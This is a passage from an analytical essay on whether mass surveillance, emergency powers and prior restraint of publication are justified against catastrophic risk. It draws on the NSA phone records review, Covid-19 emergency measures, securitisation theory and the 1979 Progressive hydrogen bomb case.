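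Bostrom's estimate for reducing the apocalyptic residual suggests roughly how far the risk would fall if surveillance stopped 99 per cent of plotters and nobody knew which kind of weapon was coming. Stopping that many is equivalent to halving their number between six and seven times. If each halving removes 5 or 10 per cent of the original risk, the system would remove between a third and two thirds of it. That would be a great achievement, but much less than the near-perfect safety that might persuade people to wear cameras for life.

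Designers could catch more plotters by lowering the software's threshold for flagging people, but it would then flag more innocent people too. It is easier to reduce both missed plotters and false alarms when the forbidden act is distinctive. Software analysing camera footage might detect someone assembling a particular device much more reliably than it could identify someone who will one day want to assemble one. But someone making a dangerous virus might look just like a student doing ordinary laboratory work.

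### What phone records achieved

A much cruder system gives some evidence of how mass surveillance works in a democracy. After the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting most Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records contained the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said. Analysts could start from a number suspected of a link to terrorism and retrieve its contacts, the contacts of those numbers, and their contacts in turn. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one starting number would lead to more than a million others.

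Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed the programme in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) assessed the programme's results. The Board is an independent federal agency and had access to classified evidence. Intelligence officials had credited two surveillance programmes with 54 successes, and the Board examined the 12 that involved the phone records.

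In five cases, the records helped show that foreign suspects or plots had no American connection. In seven, they added or confirmed details about people whom investigators already knew, and in four they supplied leads quickly during an urgent investigation. Some cases fell into more than one group. The Board found no case in which the records had directly helped discover an unknown plot or stop an attack. In seven years, they had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin of San Diego, who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The FBI had investigated Moalin several years earlier, so even he was not entirely unknown.

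Officials often cited a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway to defend collecting everyone's phone records. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the NSA discovered the plot by reading emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan whom it was already monitoring. The phone records added very little. They later supplied an unknown number belonging to one of the plotters, but the FBI already knew about him.

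A defender can reply that the programme was insurance against rare attacks. If a major plot that only bulk records could reveal occurs about once in fifty years, there is an 87 per cent chance that seven years will pass without one. This is a fair objection to judging the programme by the number of attacks it foiled. But the Board also examined how useful the records had been in real investigations, and found little evidence that their speed, breadth or five-year history had produced results that investigators could not have obtained with targeted requests.

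Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with one that left the records with telephone companies until the NSA asked for them. The Board (PCLOB) later reported that this version had cost over $100 million in three years. Errors in the data kept returning despite the agency's efforts to fix them, and the programme had become dormant. Collecting telephone records is a far simpler task than interpreting live video from billions of people.

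These results count more strongly against moderate expansions of surveillance than against the freedom tag. Phone records would not reveal someone who makes a weapon alone from ordinary materials and never calls a known terrorist, but a camera might. A government that moved towards full surveillance in stages could therefore impose serious burdens for years before it gained much protection. The Board's review also shows why people should not rely on the agencies' own lists of successes.

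### How people behave when someone may be watching

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no evidence that officials were using the phone records to harass or blackmail anyone. It still expected the programme to discourage lawful speech and association. A source who wants to speak to a journalist in confidence has reason to stay silent if the government keeps a record of every call. The Board concluded that strict rules on the use of the records could reduce this effect but not remove it.

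Jonathon Penney tried to measure such an effect in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). He compared how often people read 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects the American government associates with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after Snowden's revelations. Readership dropped suddenly, by 20 per cent or more, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, and few of these readers can have been terrorists. Other events could have affected interest in these subjects, and totals cannot show why any one person stopped reading. But the sudden fall is what one would expect if some people had become afraid to look things up.

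Surveillance in East Germany was much harsher. By the end of the 1980s the secret police, the Stasi, had nearly 200,000 informers in a population of about 16 million. Some district Stasi offices recruited more informers than others, so *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, compares otherwise similar neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. Years after reunification, people in the counties with more informers trusted strangers and institutions less, had lower incomes and were more likely to be unemployed.

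Comparing neighbours strengthens the evidence that the informers caused the difference. But Stasi informers were often colleagues and friends, so people had good reason to distrust those around them. Automated surveillance that covers everyone equally might not have the same effect. Bostrom suggests that it could increase trust, since a stranger wearing a tag would find it hard to rob anyone and escape. That might be true between strangers, but it is less likely between citizens and officials, because the officials can see the citizens' lives and decide whom to investigate.

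The freedom tag would record much more than phone calls or web visits. Someone who doubted their religion or wanted to leave a violent husband would have nowhere to talk without a microphone present. Even if no official ever listened, they couldn't be sure. Political opposition usually begins in private conversations, so fear of being recorded could weaken people's influence over their government long before anyone used the tag for repression.

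### Does repression create the people it must stop?

The astronomer Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, the people who would want to destroy civilization. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism produces a significant share of these people. If surveillance gradually turned into tyranny, it could therefore radicalize more people, which would seem to justify more surveillance.

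A novel can show how such a change might happen to someone, but not how often it does. Ćirković also cites scholars who have noted the morbid side of totalitarian ideologies, but he gives no figures. Most people who suffered under Stalin or Mao did not come to wish for the end of the world. Still, the apocalyptic residual is very small, so even a rare reaction could matter. If one person in a million already belongs to it, and repression drove one more in a million to join, the number of plotters would double.

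Ćirković's objection that repression could create more plotters is strongest against surveillance that is harsh but ineffective. If a system stopped 99 per cent of plotters, repression would have to make them a hundred times more numerous to cancel the benefit. If it stopped only half, doubling their number would be enough.

Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the black balls and avoid developing them. Ćirković argues that a good mechanic can find a fault without taking a car apart because the mechanic understands how its parts fit together. Such a map might show which few laboratories or materials needed watching, so that governments would not have to watch everyone. But a map detailed enough to help governments could also help terrorists, and the most dangerous inventions may be the hardest to predict. Ćirković accepts that if humanity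 is unlucky, something like the freedom tag could still be necessary.

### Could other inventions protect people instead?

Cheap vaccines, good masks or a way to strengthen the immune system might protect people from a deadly virus without mass surveillance, and free societies may be better at inventing them. Some opponents of surveillance conclude that the safest course is to speed up technology in general, so that protective inventions arrive sooner.

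Suppose a dangerous invention appears 20 years before its antidote, with a 5 per cent chance each year that someone will use it. The chance of a catastrophe before the antidote arrives is about 64 per cent. If faster research reduced the gap to 10 years, the chance would fall to about 40 per cent, but this benefit could disappear if faster research also made the weapon cheaper or easier to use. Even after a vaccine is invented, factories have to make it and health workers have to give it to billions of people, whereas one person could cause a catastrophe by releasing the virus once.

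Bostrom's hypothesis already allows for such defences, since he says that a period of vulnerability ends when people can afford a technology that prevents unacceptable damage. If vaccines would arrive in time, the virus does not make surveillance necessary. The possibility of vaccines is therefore a reason to doubt the hypothesis, or to hope that surveillance could be temporary, but it leaves open what to do if no defence is ready.

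A more serious objection is that governments may not use surveillance to prevent catastrophes. They often subsidise pollution and fail to solve problems they could easily solve. A world government with freedom tags might use them to find dissidents, and might develop dangerous weapons itself to deter revolts. In a note, Bostrom considers the danger that rulers with automated police and robot workers, who would need their people less than any past tyrant did, might kill enough of them to cause the devastation that surveillance was supposed to prevent. He thinks such rulers would often have little reason to, since they could keep their power and wealth without mass killing. That may be true, but past governments have killed millions of their own people for ideological reasons, even when it made their countries poorer.

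### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues that if governments wait until a dangerous invention appears to decide whether to watch everyone, they could be too late. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the following week how anyone could use it for mass murder. Governments would then have days or even hours to act, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. International agreement can take even longer. Decades after the superpowers recognised the danger of nuclear war, they had achieved only limited disarmament.

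Governments could build the system early and leave most of it switched off. The American writer Julian Sanchez, whom Bostrom quotes, imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could turn on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years. But the cameras would be hard to remove, and could "prove too potent a tool of control" if the wrong people came to power. Bostrom calls this danger turnkey totalitarianism, because a later ruler would inherit a surveillance system that was ready to use.

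The risk that a government will use surveillance to impose tyranny accumulates over time. Suppose that one government in a hundred would do so, and that a country changes its government every four years. The chance that it happens within a century is about 22 per cent. The country bears this risk even if nobody ever invents a weapon that calls for surveillance. A single global system would add the danger that Jaspers and Hook saw in a worldwide tyranny, which would leave no free country outside it. Bostrom accepts that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end permanently.

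He also argues that building early might make tyranny less likely. Officials who design a system in calm conditions can include safeguards and debate them in public, whereas those who build one in a panic after a city has been destroyed may accept almost anything. This argument is good if panicking governments would otherwise build a dangerous system, but poor if no such emergency ever comes, because the early system would then have created the means of tyranny for no reason. People could also prepare in calm conditions without building anything, for example by drafting laws that would limit emergency surveillance and set a date for ending it.

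### Limiting who sees what

Bostrom discusses structured transparency more than any other safeguard. Under it, officials receive only the information they need for an approved purpose, and several independent bodies must give permission before the system can operate. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes structured transparency as deciding who should know what, when they should know it, and what they may do with it. The idea comes from work by the American scholar Helen Nissenbaum and others, who argue that people care most about whether information flows appropriately. For example, patients want their doctors to know about their illnesses but would object if the doctors told their employers.

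*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) divides the task into several parts. Input privacy lets people contribute information without revealing anything else, and output privacy prevents anyone from inferring the private information behind a result. Verification lets people check that the information is genuine and that the result came from the agreed calculation. Flow governance determines who may change the rules.

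A freedom tag built this way might analyse video on the device and delete it immediately. It would send nothing unless it recognised an activity on a short public list, such as assembling a particular weapon, and an officer could view the recording only if several independent bodies agreed. Officials could not browse through people's lives, which would remove much of the harm to privacy.

Requiring several permissions makes abuse harder but can also delay a response. Suppose that five bodies each hold a key, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of helping a would-be tyrant. If all five keys are required, the tyrant has a one in 100,000 chance of getting them. But if each body also has a 1 per cent chance of failing to answer a genuine alarm, the system will fail to respond to about one genuine alarm in twenty. If any three keys are enough, it will fail to respond to only about one in 100,000,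 but the tyrant's chance will rise to nearly 1 per cent. These figures assume that the bodies are independent, and a ruler who can dismiss the heads of all five may be able to get the keys without corrupting anyone.

Someone must also decide which activities belong on the list. Bostrom argues only for the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and mass murder clearly qualifies. But majorities have also strongly condemned heresy and homosexuality. A government that could update the software might add attending a banned meeting to the list, and the tags would enforce the new rule as efficiently as the old one. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* notes that good privacy and verification in an information flow do not settle who has the authority to modify it. In a system covering everyone, that authority would make turnkey totalitarianism possible.

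Structured transparency is more promising where only a few activities need watching. Bostrom suggests that governments could require people to order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of letting anyone own a machine for making it. Encryption could let a supplier check orders against a list of dangerous sequences without revealing the list or the customers' other work. Most people would never notice such a system, and a tyrant who seized it would learn little about his opponents. The system could not stop someone from making a weapon of mass destruction out of glass, metal and a battery, but nobody has yet shown that such a weapon is possible.

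## Do emergency powers save lives, and do they end with the emergency?

Governments more often take extra powers after a disaster has begun, under emergency laws, than build a system of control for a disaster that may never come. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared a state of emergency because of Covid-19. A declaration usually shifts power from parliament and the courts to the president or prime minister, and often lets that leader suspend some rights. The argument from necessity most clearly supports such powers, because the danger is near and people expect to get their rights back. The argument is much weaker if the powers do not make people safer, or if governments keep them after the emergency.

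### What the law allows

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which 173 states have ratified, lets governments lawfully and temporarily suspend certain rights (derogation) when a public emergency threatens "the life of the nation" and they have officially proclaimed it. According to UN ECOSOC's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation*, guidelines that legal experts drew up in the 1980s, the danger must be actual or imminent and must affect the whole population. It must also threaten people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of institutions that protect rights, which comes close to Rawls's idea of a constitutional crisis.

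Even in an emergency, a government may suspend rights only as far as the situation strictly requires. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) applies this test to how long a suspension lasts, where it applies and what it covers. Each measure must pass the test separately, so a government cannot use a flood in one province to justify banning meetings in another. The Committee thinks that most natural disasters and industrial accidents don't require suspending rights, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already lets governments limit movement and assembly for good reasons in normal times. A government that does suspend rights must immediately tell the Covenant's other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which rights it has suspended and why.

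The closed policy described earlier would fail this test, because a 1 per cent chance of extinction over a century is not imminent and suspending free speech for a hundred years is not temporary. The Covenant's drafters were thinking of wars and uprisings, so their rules do not settle what people should do about extinction. But a government could not lawfully use Article 4 to adopt such a policy.

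Governments may never suspend some rights, even to save the nation. These include the right to life and the rights not to be tortured, enslaved or subjected to medical experiments without consent. Nobody may go to prison for being unable to pay a debt, or for an act that was legal when they did it. Everyone also keeps their status as a person before the law and their freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

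Article 4 does not give survival lexical priority, which would allow a government to torture a prisoner whenever this made the nation even slightly safer. In this part of international law, the survival of the nation can outweigh freedom of assembly but not freedom from torture, and the right to life is one of several rights with the same protection.

However, a right's place on the list does not always mean that it is as important as life. The UN Human Rights Committee explains that the bans on arbitrary killing and torture are there partly because they bind every state, whatever treaties it has signed. Freedom of thought is there because suspending it could never be necessary. Forbidding people to hold a belief will not stop a flood or an invasion, so the inclusion of freedom of thought is weak evidence of how it ranks against survival. The ban on torture is better evidence, because it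 holds even though frightened officials often believe that torture works.

The list also leaves out freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and the right to vote. Little argues in *The Right of Self-Defense and the Organic Unity of Human Rights* that these rights help protect the others, because people use them to expose and resist abuses, and that this is one reason the Nazis attacked them first. In February 1933, the day after an arsonist burned the German parliament building, President Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended freedom of speech and assembly. The decree stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945. Shue's argument for participation raises the same worry that a government can lawfully suspend the rights people would need to stop it from torturing them. The Committee has tried to narrow this gap by insisting that prisoners must always be able to challenge their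 detention in court.

### Deaths in natural disasters

Because earthquakes and hurricanes strike countries regardless of who governs them, they can be used to test whether emergency powers save lives. A comparison of up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 covers about 1,500 cases in which a disaster affected at least one person in a thousand. It scores each country's constitution on how easily the government can declare an emergency and on the powers it gains by doing so, such as dissolving parliament, seizing property, censoring the press or suspending rights. After adjustment for the number of people affected, national income, population and type of government, disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the government more power. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this difference.

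Nobody chose where the earthquakes struck, but constitutions are not assigned at random, so other differences between countries may affect the death tolls. For example, a government that can silence its critics may also neglect building standards, because fewer people dare to complain. Deaths were not clearly higher or lower when governments actually declared an emergency, although one would expect a difference if the use of these powers were killing people. The estimates are imprecise, however, perhaps because some governments use emergencies well while others abuse them. The figures therefore do not show that emergency powers cause deaths, but they also do not support the belief that governments need such powers to save people from natural disasters.

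They also show that, in severe disasters, protection against torture, killing and political imprisonment weakened more in countries whose constitutions gave the government more emergency power. In an earlier case, Rafael Trujillo had just become president of the Dominican Republic when a hurricane destroyed much of the capital in 1930. He declared martial law, imposed emergency taxes and ruled as a dictator until his assassination in 1961.

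### Covid-19

An epidemic is a better test of restrictions on liberty, since infection spreads when people move around and meet. In *Pandemic backsliding*, Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021) tracked seven kinds of violation of democratic standards by 144 governments between March and December 2020. These included discrimination, violent enforcement, official disinformation, restrictions on the media and measures with no end date. Kenyan police, for example, reportedly killed at least 21 people while enforcing curfews, and officials in the Philippines shut people in dog cages. Governments that committed more violations did not report fewer deaths from Covid-19.

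This is not evidence that lockdowns failed, because Edgell and colleagues counted a lockdown or school closure as a violation only if it was indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced. They also cite research in Africa in which stricter limits on movement reduced infections. A government might have saved many lives by closing bars even if beating people it found on the street saved none.

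The lack of a correlation could hide a real effect in either direction. If governments cracked down hardest where the virus was spreading fastest, violations could have saved lives without being associated with fewer deaths. But governments that censor journalists may also conceal deaths, which would make repression look more successful than it was. *Excess mortality*, the number of deaths from all causes above what is normal, is harder to conceal, and *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that it was lower in more democratic countries. Democracies also tend to be richer and have better hospitals, so it is hard to know how much their politics helped. Still, a government that wants to censor the press for the sake of public health should have to show that censorship helps, and the Covid-19 figures do not show that it does.

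### What frightened people will give up

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 550,000 survey responses collected in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. Early in the pandemic, 77 per cent of respondents were willing to sacrifice some civil liberties. The share ranged from 42 per cent in Japan to 83 per cent in China.

To find out whether fear caused this willingness, Alsan and colleagues compared regions where deaths rose at different times, adjusting for how strict local policies were. They also ran an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of the respondents saw pictures of overwhelmed hospitals and an explanation of how quickly the virus could spread. In both studies, people who became more worried about health became more willing to give up their own rights. A typical-sized increase in worry (one standard deviation)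 raised the share who were willing by about 10 percentage points in the regional comparison and 16 in the experiment. Worried people were also readier to act on their answers by downloading an app that would trace their contacts.

An experiment by Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, reported in *The Health of Democracies During the Pandemic*, had the opposite effect. The researchers told some of 8,206 people in five Western democracies how China and South Korea had infringed civil liberties to contain the virus. Those people became less willing to sacrifice rights and more worried about losing them in the long run. Public support for a restriction therefore depends partly on which danger people have heard about most recently. That support may be good evidence that a government can enforce a lockdown, but it is a poor measure of the value of the lost liberties.

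In every country, people with less income or education were less willing to give up rights. In the United States, Black respondents were less willing than white ones, although Covid-19 hit Black communities especially hard. Alsan and colleagues suggest that people who cannot afford lobbying or political donations have few ways to influence a government other than their ordinary democratic freedoms. If so, when a majority votes to suspend those freedoms, the outvoted minority loses more than the majority does.

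### Did the Covid-19 powers lapse?

The most visible emergency powers of the COVID-19 pandemic ended with the emergency. China, the last large country to use mass lockdowns, abandoned them in December 2022, and few governments still restricted everyday movement when the World Health Organization ended its global emergency in May 2023. Elections also recovered quickly. According to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022 but held about twice as many on time, and postponements became rarer after the first few months.

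Other abuses declined more slowly. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) kept counting violations until June 2021. The number of countries with major violations fell from 37 to 19 in a year, and the number with none doubled from 17 to 34, but average severity fell by only about a quarter. The virus was still spreading widely in June 2021, so these figures show that many governments relaxed abusive measures before the emergency ended, but not how many kept them afterwards.

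Scholars disagree about how much lasting damage the pandemic did to democracy. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, describes some studies in which the pandemic helped leaders in countries such as Hungary and El Salvador continue expanding their powers, and others in which it left existing weaknesses largely unchanged. It is hard to know what such leaders would have done without the virus. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), calls politicians' tendency to seek more power in a crisis the "stomp reflex" and warns citizens to be wary of it, according to CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (2021). People can share that worry and still believe that lockdowns saved lives, since a government that has good reason to close schools can also extend police powers without justification.

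### Time limits, parliaments and courts

Many constitutions include a sunset clause, which ends an emergency on a fixed date unless the authorities extend it. A government then loses its emergency powers if it does nothing, whereas without the clause its opponents would have to win a vote to remove them. Yet Edgell and colleagues found that 43 countries still had Covid-19 measures with no time limit in December 2020.

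How well a sunset clause limits emergency powers depends on how willing legislators are to refuse extensions. If they vote every six months and approve 90 per cent of extensions, an emergency has about a 12 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If they approve 98 per cent, the chance is about 67 per cent. The International Law Association, whose committee on human rights in emergencies reviewed three decades of state practice, found that governments have often extended emergencies far beyond the original danger. Ireland remained in an official state of emergency for almost 56 years, until 1995. Syria's lasted from 1963 to 2011, and Israel has been in one since 1948.

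Requiring a legislature to renew emergency powers can fail to end them while they are popular, as in El Salvador. In March 2022 its legislature declared an emergency against criminal gangs at the request of President Nayib Bukele. The government imprisoned more than 77,000 suspected gang members, and police made many arrests based on unverified tips. Each declaration lasts only 30 days, but Bukele's party controls the legislature and has renewed the emergency every month for years. By official figures, the murder rate fell from about 18 per 100,000 people in 2021 to about 2 in 2024. It had been falling before the emergency, but the arrests probably saved many lives. Voters may want to keep an emergency power that works, and the policy helped Bukele win re-election in 2024, which the constitution prohibited.

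Governments can also end an emergency and keep some of its powers. After terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015, the French parliament extended a state of emergency six times. It let the emergency expire in 2017, but only after putting weaker versions of several emergency powers, including house searches, into ordinary law. A sunset clause that covers only the declaration of emergency cannot prevent this.

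Courts have a mixed record of checking emergency powers. They usually accept a government's claim that an emergency exists but examine the particular measures it takes. After the attacks of September 2001, Britain's highest court agreed that the country faced an emergency but ruled that detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial was disproportionate. During the pandemic, according to Kolvani and colleagues, Lesotho's High Court ruled that the prime minister had acted illegally in shutting down parliament, and parliament went back to work. Judges in El Salvador ruled against Bukele three times over arbitrary arrests. He defied them, and in May 2021 his allies removed several of the judges.

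Judicial review can also lead to deaths. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* notes that some courts forced governments to withdraw measures that were useful against the virus, such as quarantine and testing rules. Judges know less about viruses than epidemiologists do, and a wrong ruling in the first weeks of an epidemic could be deadly. Courts can reduce this danger by giving a government a short time to correct a faulty rule instead of striking it down at once.

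Lincoln thought that an emergency could make an otherwise unlawful act lawful, while Jefferson expected officials to break the law and answer for it afterwards. One reason to write emergency powers into a constitution is to spare officials from having to break the law, but broad powers do not seem to keep governments within it. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, judged 115 of 853 declarations unlawful. Among emergencies with domestic causes, unlawful ones were more common where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that permissive emergency rules also made unlawful emergencies more likely during the pandemic.

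Autocracies broke the rules more often in the first of these studies, but Bjørnskov and Voigt found that democracies were substantially more likely to break them during the pandemic. Citizens of democracies therefore cannot assume that their governments will follow emergency law in a panic. An unlawful declaration is not necessarily harmful, since a cabinet may skip a required vote to impose a sensible quarantine.

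International notification adds a weaker check. According to the International Law Association, 107 states declared a Covid-19 emergency, and only 31 notified an international body that they were suspending rights. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) tracked 139 countries week by week. Among countries where democracy was at risk, those that formally derogated by giving such notice were less likely to adopt abusive or discriminatory policies, though they did not avoid every kind of abuse. The notice itself may not have restrained any government, because governments that care about their reputation may be both more willing to give notice and less inclined to abuse people.

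### Treating human survival as a security problem

Politicians can obtain exceptional powers without a formal emergency if they persuade people that an issue threatens the existence of something they value, usually the state. Scholars of international relations call this *securitisation*. In the theory, which Ole Wæver and others developed in Copenhagen, a speaker uses the threat to justify measures that normal politics would not allow. A government can securitise a real threat of invasion or one it has made up.

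In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposes doing this deliberately for humanity. Sears argues that human-made dangers now threaten civilization or the species, and that policies built around national security may make them worse. Under nuclear deterrence, for example, each state tries to make itself safer with weapons that endanger everyone. Sears therefore wants a security policy that protects humankind as national security protects the state. The proposal is attractive because governments spend enormous sums on defence without demanding proof that an attack is coming, but very little on preventing extinction.

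Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that the idea of security can be transferred so easily from states to humanity. Humanity has no government, they point out, so particular people would have to decide what protecting it requires. They fear rule by "a global security elite" drawn from countries that are already powerful. They add that people have committed great violence in the name of humanity and civilization, often against those they did not count as fully human. One reply is that extinction would kill everyone, so everyone benefits from preventing it, but the burdens of prevention can still fall on people who had no say. For example, a powerful state might protect the whole world from an epidemic by bombing a foreign laboratory, and the only people killed would be those who worked or lived there.

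Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and close, such as an army at the border, while a risk is a condition that might eventually lead to harm. Exceptional measures against an army can end when the army withdraws, but measures against everything that might one day cause a catastrophe have no obvious end point. If the risk were man-made viruses, for example, a sunset clause would keep coming up for renewal as long as people knew how to make them. Hobson and Corry treat Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis as the most dramatic example of this kind of thinking. That is slightly unfair to Bostrom, who did not go as far as recommending universal surveillance, though a politician who borrowed his argument might.

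Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, make a related criticism from within the study of existential risk. They argue that the field's most influential approach combines support for exceptional action with unusual moral beliefs, especially that the value of a vast future population outweighs most present concerns. They think this makes the approach particularly vulnerable to securitisation and misuse, and could even increase the danger of catastrophe. They want a wider range of people to help decide which risks to run and which precautions to take. Bernstein (2023), in *Existential security and the governance challenge*, also sees contradictions ("antinomies") in securitisation.

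Democratic control is a sensible remedy, but the survey experiments suggest that its timing matters. If people vote on restrictions after weeks of frightening news, many will accept measures they would reject in calmer times.

Sears is right that governments neglect dangers to humanity, and the critics do not show that these dangers are imaginary. But governments can take such dangers seriously without exceptional powers. In 1987 they agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life on land from ultraviolet radiation. They used an ordinary treaty, and their citizens went on protesting, publishing and voting. Governments could also regulate dangerous laboratories and stockpile vaccines through ordinary law, and save derogation for an actual outbreak, which could meet the test in Article 4. This would not be enough against a virus that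 spread too fast for any response once an outbreak began. Restrictions to stop someone from making such a virus would have to start years earlier. Since nobody could say when they would end, a government should seek them through ordinary legislation, which courts can review and a later parliament can repeal.

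## When may dangerous research and publication be stopped?

A virus or a bomb is harder to make if few people know how. Governments have therefore sometimes refused to pay for dangerous research and, more rarely, forbidden people to publish it. An order that forbids publication in advance is called a prior restraint. American courts accept prior restraints much less readily than punishment after publication, partly because readers cannot judge whether the government was right to suppress something they have never seen. In 1979 a federal judge nevertheless imposed one on a magazine and defended it with the argument from necessity.

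### The hydrogen bomb article

The Progressive, a left-wing monthly, wanted to show that official secrecy was keeping the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. Its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had taken only a few college science courses, to investigate. According to *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), written by four physicists who had submitted evidence against the government in the case, Morland spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and questioning officials. By the end, he had a rough account of how the parts of a hydrogen bomb work together.

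According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy in February 1979 and asked it to check the facts. The department answered that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors declined, and the government sued on 8 March.

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified it. The Act forbids anyone to disclose such data with reason to believe that the disclosure will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The government read the Act as covering Morland's work even though he had used public sources. On that reading, a writer who combined facts from encyclopedias in the right way could create a state secret without seeing a classified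 document. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

Both sides submitted sworn statements. Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, swore that the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described. The secretaries of state and defense warned that publication would help the bomb spread. The magazine's experts replied that any diligent reader could find the same information, and that other countries had it or could get it. Warren considered appointing independent experts but decided that they would only add to the conflicting opinions, so he had to decide for himself which physicists to believe.

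Warren found that some of the article's main concepts were not public. He thought it was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide to the hydrogen bomb, since building one takes a large, advanced industry and a team of talented scientists. But he worried that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive lines of research. He noted that French physicists in the 1930s had overlooked a basic point about chain reactions, and that no other physicist noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American success, so he thought even a delay could matter. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

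On 26 March he gave the two sides a few hours to accept mediation. They did not agree, and he forbade the magazine to publish the technical parts until the court reached a final decision.

### Judge Warren's argument

Warren thought that some rights are more central than others. A right to life, for example, must matter more than a right not to have soldiers quartered in one's home. People cannot enjoy freedom of speech, worship or the press, he wrote, "unless one first enjoys the freedom to live". He allowed that in the long run someone might prefer death to life without liberty. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he reasoned, he would seriously damage its freedom, but a later court could correct the mistake. If he wrongly let it publish, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", after which "the right to publish becomes moot".

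All of this could be true without justifying the order, because it shows only that survival should come before publishing an article when people must choose between them. Warren asked whether the choice was so stark and answered that only time could tell. Yet he had just found that the article might let some country build a weapon sooner. For this to end in annihilation, the country would also have to start a war it would not otherwise have started, and the war would have to kill everyone.

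The fact that dead people cannot publish would be just as true if the risk were a million times smaller, so the argument leaves out the size of the risk. Invented figures show why the size matters. Suppose publication had a 10 per cent chance of giving one more country the hydrogen bomb five years early, that this country had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of starting a nuclear war, and that one such war in a hundred would kill everyone. Publication would then have raised the chance of extinction by about one in 200,000. With 4.4 billion people alive in 1979, that is about 22,000 expected deaths, which is a good reason to hold back a magazine article. But the reason depends on the figures, and on whether the order would keep the design secret.

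Warren's comparison of mistakes also assumed that only publication could lead to an irreversible disaster. DeVolpi and colleagues point out that the United States decided to develop the hydrogen bomb after a secret debate. In October 1949 an official committee of scientists advised against it, and two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing". The government did not declassify their report until 1974. DeVolpi and colleagues think a public debate might have delayed the bomb and given countries a chance to agree not to build it. That is speculative, since Soviet scientists had the idea independently. But if it is possible, secrecy may have contributed to the danger Warren was trying to prevent.

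His argument about technical details was stronger, since someone can support or oppose nuclear weapons without knowing how one works. DeVolpi and colleagues had themselves advised the magazine that Morland could make his case with much less detail. But Morland was arguing that the famous secret was not a secret, and the best evidence for this was that an amateur had worked it out. Under the order, he could still make that claim but could not publish the details that would prove it.

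### Why the government gave up

The government's case weakened within months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a 1956 report on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials there had declassified it by mistake, but Warren ruled that this did not make the information public. DeVolpi and colleagues complained to a senator that the government's public affidavits in the lawsuit had confirmed that Morland's design was essentially right, which no outsider could have known. The Department of Energy responded by classifying their letter, and according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, seven newspapers then published it.

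Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had run a design-your-own-H-bomb contest as a hobby, compiled another design from public sources and sent it to a different senator. The department classified that letter too. The Madison Press Connection printed it on 16 September 1979, and the Justice Department dropped the case the next day, as The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported. The Progressive ran Morland's article unaltered in November, having lost six months and spent $150,000 on legal costs. The government prosecuted nobody, and no higher court decided whether information can lawfully be born secret.

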